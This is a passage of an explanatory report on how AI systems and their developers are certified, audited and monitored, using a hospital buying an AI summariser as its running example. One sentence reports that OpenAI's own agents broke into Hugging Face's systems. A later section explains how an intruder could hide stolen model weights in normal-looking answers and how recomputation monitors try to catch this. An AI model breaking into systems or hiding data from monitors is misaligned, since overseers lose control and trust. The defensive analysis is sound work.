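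The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework* page gives examples of products that the EUCC covers, including firewalls, routers, operating systems, databases and smart cards. It also lists data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction and could help isolate a cluster. AI models and data centres are not among the examples. An operator can buy certified parts, but each certificate depends on the assumptions in its security target, for example that the device sits in a locked room and that its administrators are trustworthy. The laboratory does not visit the operator to check that these assumptions hold.

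Evaluation is also slow. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which it took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not seek certification because of the cost. That delay may be acceptable for a smart card that changes little over several years, but a developer that wants certified accelerators could find a newer generation on sale before the laboratory has finished evaluating the current one.

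### Services and deployed systems

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant, though companies often call it a certificate. Its criteria, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company chooses which of these subjects to include, though in practice security is always one of them.

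The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) sets out what a Type 2 report contains. The company describes its system and asserts that its controls worked throughout a stated period. The auditor gives an opinion on those claims and lists the tests that support that opinion. A Type 1 report covers only whether the controls were suitably designed. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is an example from an organisation that evaluates AI companies.

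In both types the standard of proof is "reasonable assurance", which allows for some failures. Suppose a developer requires a manager to approve every new account on its storage system. The developer created 400 accounts during the year, one of them without approval, and the auditor checks a random sample of 25. The chance of missing the unapproved account is 375/400, or about 94 per cent. The auditor could then truthfully report no exceptions in the sample, even if a thief had used that account.

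The auditor tests controls but isn't required to attack the system. The company can commission a penetration test as one of several ways to check its own security, and the auditor may look at the result. The hospital also needs to check how the report treats suppliers, because the company can "carve out" a supplier's controls so that the auditor doesn't examine them. A developer that rents its cluster could therefore get a clean report without the auditor examining the cluster operator's building or management controllers.

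The American Institute of CPAs has another examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, which would suit the hospital better than SOC 2 in some ways. It normally covers the whole organisation, including controls that suppliers carry out. Anyone may read the report, whereas a SOC 2 report is only for people who know enough about the system, such as customers and regulators.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Under its traditional route, an independent assessor checks the service against controls from NIST's security catalogue and runs a penetration test. A federal agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider must keep scanning for flaws and undergo a new assessment each year, so the approval has no simple expiry date. The levels (Low, Moderate and High) reflect how much harm a breach would do, not how strong an attacker the service can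 stop.

The approval also applies only to a particular version of a service. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists FedRAMP Low and Moderate for two government products and for none of its eight ordinary business products. One of the two is a version of the company's programming interface that supports certain models through a separate government address. If the hospital buys the ordinary interface, the approval doesn't apply to what it uses.

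HITRUST, a certification organisation with roots in health care, offers an AI security certification for organisations that deploy AI systems. An outside assessor checks the organisation's controls, then HITRUST reviews the work and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the assessment it is attached to. The requirements include security evaluations such as red teaming, but the assessor's task is to confirm that the organisation carried them out.

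HITRUST is unusually open about what its certification leaves out. The certification covers security, and HITRUST lists fairness, privacy and harm to individuals as separate risks that need other assessments. It also says that its requirements are not exhaustive. A hospital's HITRUST-certified summariser could therefore omit half of a patient's allergies without making the certificate inaccurate.

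AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying a model's behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025. Its requirements cover an agent's reliability and safety as well as its security. Independent testers attack the agent before certification and again at least every quarter, and the certificate lasts a year. The company has a reason to test strictly if it bears part of any insured losses, but it also gains customers by certifying more agents. AIUC-1 applies to the agent that a business deploys, so the hospital would learn little from it about the data centre where the developer trained the underlying model.

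| Scheme | What the statement is about | Main evidence | Does anyone attack the system? | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Documents, interviews, records | No | Three years, with yearly surveillance |
| Common Criteria and EUCC | A product in a defined setting | Design documents and laboratory tests | Yes, a laboratory | Up to five years for the EUCC |
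| SOC 2 Type 2 | Controls over a described service | Samples of records from a past period | The auditor need not | No expiry; covers a stated period |
| FedRAMP (traditional route) | A cloud service for US agencies | Control assessment and scans | Yes, by penetration test | As long as monitoring continues |
| HITRUST AI | Security of a deployed AI system | Assessor's check of controls | The organisation arranges its own tests | One or two years |
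| AIUC-1 | An AI agent in use | Control review and technical tests | Yes, at least quarterly | One year |

### Two true statements about one company

OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, yet AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If a thief also copied a model's weights from OpenAI's research cluster, a customer might reasonably feel misled by the certificate and the report, but neither the certifier nor the auditor would have said anything false.

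Under ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier has stated that OpenAI operates an AI management system that meets the standard. OpenAI says this system covers the AI it makes and supplies to consumers and businesses, which includes the model that AISI manipulated. But the certification means that OpenAI has a working process for finding and treating risks, and a company with such a process can still release a flawed model. If OpenAI had learned about the jailbreak and ignored it, contrary to its own procedure, the auditors would have had grounds to object at their next visit.

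In a SOC 2 report covering a period of time, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls in the company's description were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout that period. The controls must give reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments to customers, judged by the criteria the company chose. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists the latest period as 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and the criteria as security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The report covers the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and several versions of ChatGPT and related products for businesses.

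A theft from a research cluster outside those services would not contradict the auditor's opinion. A theft from the servers that run the API would be harder to reconcile with it, because controls on those servers should fall within the scope. The opinion could still be correct if the controls had worked as described and the thief had got round them, or if they had failed after 30 June. Confidentiality controls can also work as intended during the jailbreak, because they are meant to stop one customer from reading another's data, not to stop a customer from getting the model to break its own rules.

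OpenAI's list of criteria for its SOC 2 report omits processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The omission is a reminder that the auditor wasn't asked whether the hospital's summaries were right, although including the criterion would not have made the report a medical evaluation.

The hospital can learn more from the documents behind the badges. The SOC 2 report shows which suppliers the auditor left out and which tests found exceptions. For an ISO certificate, a company writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it chose and its reasons for excluding others. A hospital worried about stolen model weights could look for controls on the system that stores them and ask who tested those controls.

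### A baseline for AI security

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published EN 304 223 in early 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and is based on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement, and assign duties to developers, system operators and the people responsible for data.

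The standard covers topics that general security standards cover only briefly, such as tampering with training data, attacks through a model's inputs and the protection of the model itself. Developers must test a model's security before releasing it. The standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them, so a developer that relied on its own staff could still conform.

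EN 304 223 lists requirements, but certifying systems against them would also require rules on which evidence counts, how many systems to sample, who may do the assessment and what happens when the model changes. Existing schemes could supply some of these rules. For example, SOC 2 auditors could report on a developer's controls against the ETSI requirements, or a certifier could add the requirements to an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. Either would be an improvement for the hospital, because the auditors would at least ask about AI.

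However, the standard sets only a baseline. A certifier could confirm that a developer tested its model and protected its weights, but the standard has no scale like RAND's, so two developers could conform with defences of very different strength. It would probably work best as the minimum for ordinary business systems, with a separate requirement for any facility that a state might want to attack.

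### Who certifies the testers

Another approach is to certify the testers. On 18 May 2026, Singapore announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme for companies that look for weaknesses in AI systems, including by jailbreaking them (EDB, 2026). The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator IMDA, runs the programme. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA named the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

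The foundation checks whether a firm can carry out the tests it claims to offer, using guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts one year and recognises specific skills, so a firm that is good at testing chatbots may not be accredited to test other systems. If the hospital's vendor mentions an accredited tester, the hospital should ask what the accreditation covers.

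The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* explains that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. A test covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time, and the customer remains responsible for the remaining risks. It does not cover later updates or problems from connections with other companies' software.

The programme also has an industrial purpose. Firms pay no fees and are introduced to possible customers, and they are expected to commit to doing business in Singapore. These are sensible ways to start a market in which buyers struggle to identify competent testers. But an excellent foreign firm with no plans in Singapore would not qualify, so a lack of accreditation is weak evidence that a tester is not competent.

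*Testing the testers*, from Compare the Cloud, reports that CREST, an international non-profit that accredits security firms, has introduced an accreditation for testing generative AI. The accreditation is meant to show buyers which firms understand weaknesses, such as prompt injection, that an ordinary penetration tester may never have encountered.

Accredited firms may still use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. A common method would help the hospital compare two vendors' test reports, but testers who followed it too closely might miss an attack that was unknown when the standard was written.

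### Britain's choice to start with people

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance services. It could help to build a profession with its own qualifications, certify assurance processes such as bias audits, or rely on accreditation of assurance firms. It chose the profession as the near-term priority. A consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information assessors need from their clients. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors because their part of the market is relatively mature.

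The British government counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which it valued at about £1 billion in 2024, but said the quality of what they sold was unclear. Certificates of competence already existed, though none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. Assurance firms told the government they struggled to find people with a combination of technical, legal and governance skills, and that many firms had to train their own auditors.

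The roadmap excludes the certification of AI products from its scope without explaining why. It says the government held back from certifying assurance processes because good practice and technical standards are still developing, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification can also make it harder for firms to change their methods, and small firms may be unable to afford it. The main obstacles to accreditation were the small number of suitable standards and the variety of services on offer.

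These reasons apply at least as strongly to certificates for AI systems. If experts don't yet agree on how to audit a model for bias, it is premature to certify that the model is unbiased. The argument is weaker for parts of security on which specialists do agree. For example, an assessor can already check whether an engineer can copy the weights without a second person's approval, and waiting for the profession to mature would delay such checks.

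Qualifying people first is defensible because it would make any later certificate more credible, but a qualification doesn't give an auditor access to the storage system or remove the conflict of interest when the developer pays. The roadmap proposes guidelines on sharing information to address the access problem, possibly backed by government measures later.

The consortium now exists. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes an initial one-year term led by BCS, the British professional body for computing. BSI and UKAS, both founding members, bring a great deal of experience. But BSI sells certification and UKAS charges for accreditation, so the independent experts and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, can usefully ask whether a proposed qualification is worth its cost.

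### Training facilities and state attackers

None of these schemes certifies that a frontier training facility is secure against state attackers, and no other public scheme in force appears to do so. The SL5 draft standard comes closest, but it has no independent certifier.

The label "high" may suggest more security than a scheme has certified. In FedRAMP, it means that a breach would do severe harm. In the EUCC, it means that a product has passed a demanding evaluation, which ENISA links to the risk of the product's intended use. A developer could use a FedRAMP High cloud service and EUCC "high" smart cards even if no one had examined whether a state could bribe its engineers or tamper with its accelerators.

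Combining certificates would not solve this problem either. An attacker could start with a technician at an operator certified to ISO/IEC 27001, use a management controller that was carved out of the developer's SOC 2 report, and take the model weights through a connection that a certified firewall correctly allows as authorised. The certificates and the report could all still be accurate, because nobody had assessed the whole route.

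The closest precedent is government approval of rooms and computer systems for classified information. Inspectors consider the threat from foreign intelligence services, and the SL5 draft uses many of the same building rules. But the approvals are meant to protect the government's own secrets, and a private developer generally needs a government sponsor before it can seek one. Room approval covers construction, locks and alarms, so a developer that built its cluster in an approved room would still have to show that its software, suppliers and staff could resist the same attackers.

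## Whether a certificate can hold for a system that keeps changing

Most certificates last between one and five years, but the developer in the hospital example may replace its model every six weeks. Between replacements, it adjusts the filters, gives the model new tools and updates the servers' software. Many of these changes are repairs that nobody would want the developer to stop making, but the certifier examined the system before they were made.

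### The argument from change

A sceptic could argue against certifying AI systems as follows:

1. A certificate describes the system that the certifier tested.
2. AI systems and the attacks on them change within weeks.
3. Within weeks, therefore, the certificate describes a different system or an outdated threat.
4. It therefore misleads customers who still rely on it.

If a developer replaces its model every six weeks, the tested version is in service for about 12 per cent of a one-year certificate and 4 per cent of a three-year one. Testing every version would only partly solve this, because tests take time. If each assessment starts on release day and takes three weeks, customers use an untested model half of the time. By the end of a six-month Common Criteria evaluation, the developer would have released about four newer versions. It could wait for the result before each release, but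 that would delay its security fixes.

Product certificates describe only what the certifier tested. In an example from CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a certificate for version 1.0 of a product doesn't cover version 1.0.1. A management-system certificate remains true when the model changes, but only because it contains so little information about the old model.

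An AI system's model and filters change within weeks, but the building, the guards and the vetting of staff mostly do not change that quickly. Even equipment that has not changed for years may be vulnerable to a new attack, which somebody can publish on any day.

A certificate can still hold after a system changes, because a change matters only if it affects what the certifier found. Suppose the certifier found that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval. If the developer stores a new model in the same system under the same rules, that finding is still true. Jailbreak results are much more likely to become outdated when the model changes. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's own cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the older figure was useless for predicting how the newer model would do. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether a certificate still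 holds, because one wrong filter setting can do more harm than a whole new model.

Common Criteria certificates usually last five years. But *Certificate validity* (2021), from the Common Criteria's own development board (CCDB), states that they "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance", because nobody can predict new methods of attack. The five-year period is administrative and determines, for instance, how long a product stays on the public list. A buyer who sees an expiry date four years away is unlikely to guess this, so an old certificate may mislead them.

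The argument is therefore strong against a certificate that covers a model's behaviour until a fixed date, but weaker against one that covers things that change slowly or that expires when the facts it is based on change.

### Certifying what changes slowly

Brundage and colleagues propose assessing each part of a system as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and general security once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the configuration and the model's behaviour. A certifier following this plan could certify the operator's building, staff vetting and process for repairing flaws, and rely on the monitoring software to check the model.

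Certifying only the parts that change slowly suits the protection of weights, because a thief has to get past doors, accounts and networks that usually outlast any one model. It does little for the hospital's other worry, misread letters, because those are a fault of the model. Such a certificate could stay accurate for years by leaving out what the hospital most wants to know.

The repair process is probably the most useful thing to certify. An auditor can take the last 50 urgent findings and count how many the developer fixed within two weeks. That record is some evidence of how the developer will treat the next flaw, even in a model that doesn't exist yet. But a repair process that usually changes slowly can also change suddenly. If the developer dismisses a third of its security staff, last year's record of prompt repairs loses most of its value as evidence.

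### Conditions that end a finding

A validity condition is a stated fact that must stay true for an audit finding or certificate to remain in force. Suppose a red team with an engineer's account spent twelve weeks trying to copy a model's weights and failed. The finding might depend on three facts: the storage system runs the same access software, no more than twelve people can read the weights, and the cap on outbound data is still 1 megabit per second. If a thirteenth person gets access, the finding lapses until somebody reviews it. Brundage and colleagues call this "live certification". They want each certificate to name the model version, safety configuration and deployment method it depends on, and to define which changes require a new evaluation.

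*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, shows how a company might track which evidence still holds. Its register records, for each piece of evidence, the claim it supports, the exact configuration tested, the person responsible, a review date and the events that would invalidate the evidence. It also lists the components the evidence depends on and how critical each one is. A change to a component may then have no effect on the evidence, require a person to review it, or require a retest. For example, a new prompt for the summariser would require a retest of its accuracy but would not affect the findings about door locks.

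This saves a lot of pointless testing if the developer lists the dependencies correctly. If it forgets to list that the protection of the weights depends on the job scheduler, nobody will get a warning when an engineer replaces the scheduler. Auditors could look for such gaps by checking whether the register would have flagged the changes that caused past incidents.

Findings should also lapse one at a time. Suppose a certificate rests on 20 conditions, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of failing in any month. The chance that all 20 hold for a month is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, and the chance that they all hold for a year is below 1 per cent. A certificate that lapsed entirely when any condition failed would rarely last until its expiry date, and customers would soon ignore the lapses.

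The hardest question is how large a change must be to invalidate a certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold comparable to the ones accountants use. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act tests whether a change is a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that this is a change the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

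Providers can avoid this by agreeing changes before the first assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how a provider can define the permitted updates and the shifts in performance it expects. The hospital's vendor might commit to monthly retraining and an error rate below 2 per cent on a fixed set of letters. This arrangement is sensible for accuracy but riskier for security, because an update could stay within the agreed error rate and still make the model easier to manipulate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also lists as unresolved how the triggers for a new security assessment relate to those for a substantial modification. A new attack may call for a new security assessment even when nobody has modified the system.

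Someone also has to prove that a certificate still holds after a change. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the aviation rules for tools used in certifying aircraft software. If a tool's environment changes, its approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must analyse which parts of the approval to renew. The same default would suit the system that stores the weights, where a mistake would be very harmful and changes are fairly rare. If it applied to every routine patch, developers would have a reason to leave known flaws unfixed to protect their certificates.

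### Evidence between audits

A yearly auditor may discover a failed condition eleven months late. Machines can check some conditions far more often.

With hardware attestation, a chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. An auditor's computer can compare this fingerprint every hour with that of the software the auditor examined. If the fingerprint also covers the file of weights, the next check will detect a swapped model. But attestation can't show whether a change is harmful, or whether the original software was any good. It also depends on the chipmaker's keys staying secret.

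In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. To guard against an intruder rebuilding the whole chain, the company can regularly send the latest fingerprint to the auditor. The log is then good evidence that nobody has rewritten the record, though not about actions the system failed to record.

A limit on outbound data is easier to check, since a separate device can measure the traffic and report any excess. But a public service needs a limit so high that someone could send out stolen weights, hidden among the answers to customers, without exceeding it.

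### Checking answers for hidden weights

Rinberg and colleagues designed their November 2025 method for a situation in which an intruder controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the model's weights in its answers by altering the choice of words. The answers still read normally, so a filter that looks for strange messages would probably miss them.

The server chooses each token using random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question, settings and seed can therefore work out which token should come next at each point in the answer. To hide data in the answer, the intruder has to send some tokens that the model would not have chosen.

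In this defence, the gateway records every question, answer and seed in a tamper-evident log. A separate, isolated computer recalculates a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model. It can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than generating the answer did. It then scores each mismatch by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it, and the security team investigates the suspicious ones.

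Mismatches occur even without tampering because computers round numbers, and the rounding varies slightly with server load. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of tokens were open to such variation, and an intruder can hide data in the choice of those tokens. As a rough illustration, a free choice among 131,072 tokens can carry 17 bits, while a choice between two carries one. If only 2 per cent of positions offer a choice between two tokens, the average is 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1 per cent of the unrestricted amount. This is of the same order as the reported result for the 30-billion-parameter model, which was less than 0.5 per cent.

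That result holds only if the checking computer can be trusted, the log is complete, the intruder can't predict which answers the computer will check, and the weights can't leave by any other route. The paper assumes these conditions, but an auditor could inspect each one and make the certificate's validity depend on it.

The rate of false alarms is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 in 100 in their abstract and as 1 in 10,000 in their introduction. If the rate applies to single tokens, a rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five false alarms in an honest answer of 500 tokens, which is more than a security team could tolerate. At 1 in 10,000, about one such answer in twenty would produce a false alarm, which would be acceptable.

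*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that the alarm needed improvement. The study set the original classifier to sound an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. The alarm sounded on nearly every stream of honest answers and missed every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed. The original paper, which Warr also worked on, had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

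The new test adds up weak evidence across whole answers. If honest traffic keeps resembling the sample used to set up the test, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is below 1 per cent. On four models it caught the attacker who did not know the seed every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch. On one model the test caught leaks of 0.026 bits per token in every trial, but on another it missed leaks of 0.030 bits per token in every trial, each 250 answers long.

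A leak that slow is a minor threat to the weights. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day produces about 250 billion tokens, assuming four bytes per token. At 0.030 leaked bits per token, a one-terabyte model would take almost three years to leak, even if every answer carried part of it. As with the bandwidth cap, though, a short note about a training method would still leak within seconds.

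Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that the monitor, too, may need a new calibration if the mix of questions or the serving software changes. Their calibration used only 250 honest answers per model, so a developer could quickly repeat it for every release. The developer would have to use a trusted server, because if an intruder is already leaking data during the calibration, the monitor will treat the leak as normal.

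### How existing schemes handle changes

The Common Criteria have rules for changes to certified products. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the manufacturer analyses the impact of each change and sends a report to the certification body. If the body agrees that the impact is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate, which is called maintenance. A major change requires re-evaluation and a new certificate, though the laboratory can reuse earlier work. If the product is the same but attackers have improved, the laboratory can repeat its vulnerability analysis and tests, which is called re-assessment. FMV (2025), the Swedish certification body, now follows a February 2024 version of these rules and still offers maintenance and re-evaluation.

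AI certifiers should copy the distinction between a changed product and a changed threat. A product can go through maintenance several times without anyone testing it against a new attack, because maintenance covers only changes to the product. The European scheme, the EUCC, adds a faster route for repairs. Its rules, which Lexaris reproduces, let a certificate cover patches that the manufacturer applies under a process the assessors have already examined. Under an amendment on EUR-Lex, the certification body should withdraw the certificate if a product fails its re-assessment, and may issue a new one with a different scope.

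FedRAMP has gone further towards continuous evidence. Its new 20x route relies on *Key Security Indicators*, measurements meant to show that protections are working. The pilot rules in *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to check machines at least every seven days, or every three under the stricter requirement, and everything else every three months. If a check stopped working, the provider had to treat that as a vulnerability. Assessors could not rely on screenshots and had to examine the process that produced the evidence.

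This is a better model for AI infrastructure than a yearly file of documents, but the evidence for it is still thin. According to FedRAMP (2026), the second phase of the pilot received 14 qualifying submissions and led to its first authorisations on 6 March 2026. FedRAMP is also deliberately vague about what each provider should measure, so two providers may report figures that a customer can't compare.

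FedRAMP also changed its rules on notice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that providers used to give 30 days' warning of every significant change. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the notice now depends on the type of change.

| Type of change | Example | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, added capacity | None |
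| Adaptive | A new model in an approved AI service, with no customer data going to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects customer data in a different way | At least 30 business days before the change, with further notices later |

The provider decides which type a change is, and must keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. Letting the provider decide is practical for thousands of small changes, but a provider in a hurry has a reason to classify a transformative change as adaptive.

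A European research project, CertifAI, tried to build tools for continuous certification. It ran from September 2023 to August 2026 with about €3.9 million of EU funding. DNV's *CertifAI* describes software that would collect evidence throughout a product's life, track new risks and help prepare for recertification. The partners planned five trials, in settings such as rail systems, smart grids and autonomous maritime drones. The project is mainly about using AI to certify digital products, and none of the settings DNV lists is an AI data centre. DNV, itself a certifier, gives no figures for time saved or flaws found. It says that using AI systems to monitor and assure other AI systems needs more research.

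### Four hard cases

Suppose the developer silently replaces the model behind the hospital's summariser and keeps the product's name. Under the Common Criteria, the old certificate would not cover the new version. FedRAMP would probably treat the change as adaptive, so customers might hear about it two weeks later, a third of the way through the model's six weeks in service. Findings about the model's behaviour should lapse at once, but findings about the building can stand. The hospital could also ask for the right to keep the old version until somebody has tested the new one. Attestation or recalculating the answers could reveal the swap. Rinberg and colleagues report that a method closely related to recalculation can almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy whose numbers have been rounded to 4 bits, within 300 tokens.

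When a researcher publishes a new attack, the system itself has not changed, so every fingerprint still matches and every automated check still passes. The Common Criteria provide for re-assessment, but often only after someone requests it. An AI certificate should set a deadline, perhaps a week, for trying the attack on the certified system. The affected finding would lapse if the attack worked or the deadline passed without a test. It should not lapse on the day of publication, because a rival could then suspend a developer's certificate by posting a doubtful claim.

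The hospital might give the summariser a tool for sending email. The model would be the same, but a malicious letter could now make it send out patients' records. This would probably count as a transformative change under FedRAMP's rules, and *R-BED* includes tools and permissions among the components to track. The earlier finding on prompt injection should lapse before the tool goes live. Because the hospital made the change, the developer may not know about it, and the developer's certificate can't cover the resulting system.

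Finally, the operator might rent the neighbouring racks to a new tenant, which is routine for a cloud service built to be shared by strangers. If the red team played a hostile tenant and failed to reach the developer's machines, the finding can stand. It has to lapse if the certifier assumed that the developer had the building to itself, because the new tenant's staff may now walk past the developer's servers. Only the operator knows who is moving in, so its contract with the developer should require it to tell the developer about new tenants.

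### False confidence

Even a certificate that expires on time could do harm if customers or managers trust it too much. Critics usually point to certified companies that attackers later breached. The American retailer Target passed its assessment under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. About two months later, intruders got in with a contractor's stolen login and took some 40 million card numbers. The payment processor Heartland Payment Systems passed in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that intruders had collected card data on its network during 2008. The theft affected more than 100 million cards.

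These cases prove that a certified company can suffer a disastrous breach, but they don't show whether certification works. Even if only 1 per cent of the nearly 100,000 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates belonged to companies that suffered a breach in a given year, critics could cite more than 900 examples. A useful test would compare the breach rate of certified companies with that of similar companies that have no certificate.

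In 2018, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson compared changes in reported breaches at US hospitals that had declared they met federal standards for electronic records with changes at similar hospitals that had not. The standards included a review of security risks. The hospitals that met them had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Their accidental internal breaches rose at first, perhaps because staff had become better at noticing them, and then fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between meeting the standards and malicious acts by insiders. The hospitals had made the declarations themselves, so a strict outside audit might reduce breaches more.

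Weak certificates may even attract untrustworthy companies. In 2011 Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried the TRUSTe privacy seal with websites that did not, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. A dishonest site has more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's was easy to get. Sites with a competing seal that had stricter requirements did somewhat better. AI certifiers that compete for customers by making their tests easier could run into the same problem.

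The British government reports a more encouraging figure for Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic precautions such as prompt updates and sensible access rights. Organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek the certificate, which probably explains part of the difference, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the precautions help too. They mainly protect against unskilled attackers, so the figure gives little reason to expect them to stop a state.

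Defenders of certification reply that the breached companies had stopped following the standard. Visa said in 2009 that investigators had never found a company that was fully compliant when it was breached. But investigators who know how the thieves got in also know where to look for a lapse, and with hundreds of requirements they can find one at almost any company. If every breach proves that the company was not compliant, no breach can count against the standard. Still, if companies do fall out of compliance between yearly assessments, that is a good argument for validity conditions and more frequent checks.

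A better defence of certificates is that without them, customers would have to rely on the vendor's word. The hospital is better off with a narrow, accurate certificate than with a sales brochure, provided it can see what the certificate covers and which findings have lapsed. The danger is greater at the developer, where a manager may use a new certificate to justify postponing the next red-team exercise.

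Counts of breaches will not soon show whether certification makes frontier AI developers more secure. Suppose six developers each have a 10 per cent chance of having a model's weights stolen in any year, and certification halves that chance. Over ten years one would expect six thefts without certification and three with it, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

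## Who would require regular certification

Nearly every certificate an AI developer can hold today is voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail an assessment can choose not to apply. A hospital can ask its AI vendor for a certificate, but it can't insist on one if the other vendors don't have one either. Governments could make certification mandatory, and insurers and large customers could make it expensive to go without.

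### The argument for a requirement

The case for making certification compulsory has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot see how secure an AI company is.
2. The company does not bear the whole cost of a failure.
3. Independent assessors can measure what matters.
4. The benefits of regular certification exceed its costs.

If all four are true, companies left to themselves will buy too little security and too few audits.

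Brundage and colleagues give good support for the first premise. They point out that most outside assessments of AI companies use only public information and public products, which rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. When a company grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Some details of a company's security have to stay secret, so publishing everything would not solve the problem.

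Developers may seek certification voluntarily if buyers know what a missing certificate means. Once the most secure developer has a certificate, the second most secure looks bad without one, so it applies too, and eventually only the least secure are left without. But a hospital comparing certificates that cover different things probably doesn't know what a missing one means. Customers also reward only the security they need themselves. The hospital would pay more to keep its letters private, but it gains little if the developer keeps its model weights from a foreign state.

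The second premise concerns losses that fall largely on people other than the developer. Suppose a theft of the weights would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $900 million, through attacks that the thief carries out with the model. An audit programme costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 4 to 3 per cent. This saves the developer an average of $1 million a year, which is less than the programme costs, so the developer turns it down. But the programme would save the developer and everyone else a combined average of $10 million a year, more than three times its cost.

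Liability law could in principle fix this without certificates. If courts made the developer pay for all the harm, it would have reason to choose the right audits itself, and it knows its own systems better than a regulator does. Liability is a serious alternative for the hospital's leaked letters, because the victims can trace the loss and the developer can afford to pay. It works much less well for stolen weights, because investigators may never establish which model helped an attacker, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

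Assessors can measure some important things, such as access to a model's weights, but they have no agreed test for fairness or for resistance to attacks by the most capable states. Requiring certification makes this gap more harmful, because companies will move money towards whatever assessors check.

Requiring certification by law may also lock in a weak standard. In 2017 NIST advised against making people change their passwords at regular intervals, because people who have to do so tend to pick weaker ones. The version of the payment-card industry's standard in force until March 2024 still required a change every 90 days. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting only the goal in the law and leaving the method to a technical committee that can revise it. But many of the people qualified to serve on it work for the developers, who have an interest in requiring what they already do.

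The fourth premise is the least certain. In the example, the audits are worth their cost only if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than 0.3 percentage points ($3 million divided by $1 billion). Nobody has measured how much audits reduce that chance at AI companies. If the audits took engineers away from repairs and the reduction was only 0.1 points, they would cost society $2 million a year more than they saved.

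Certification would also cost small companies proportionally more. The cheapest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 0.1 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $500 million a year, but 6 to 12 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million. A universal requirement would therefore protect the largest firms from competition. Exempting small companies would solve most of this problem, but it would also exempt small data-centre operators that store a large developer's weights.

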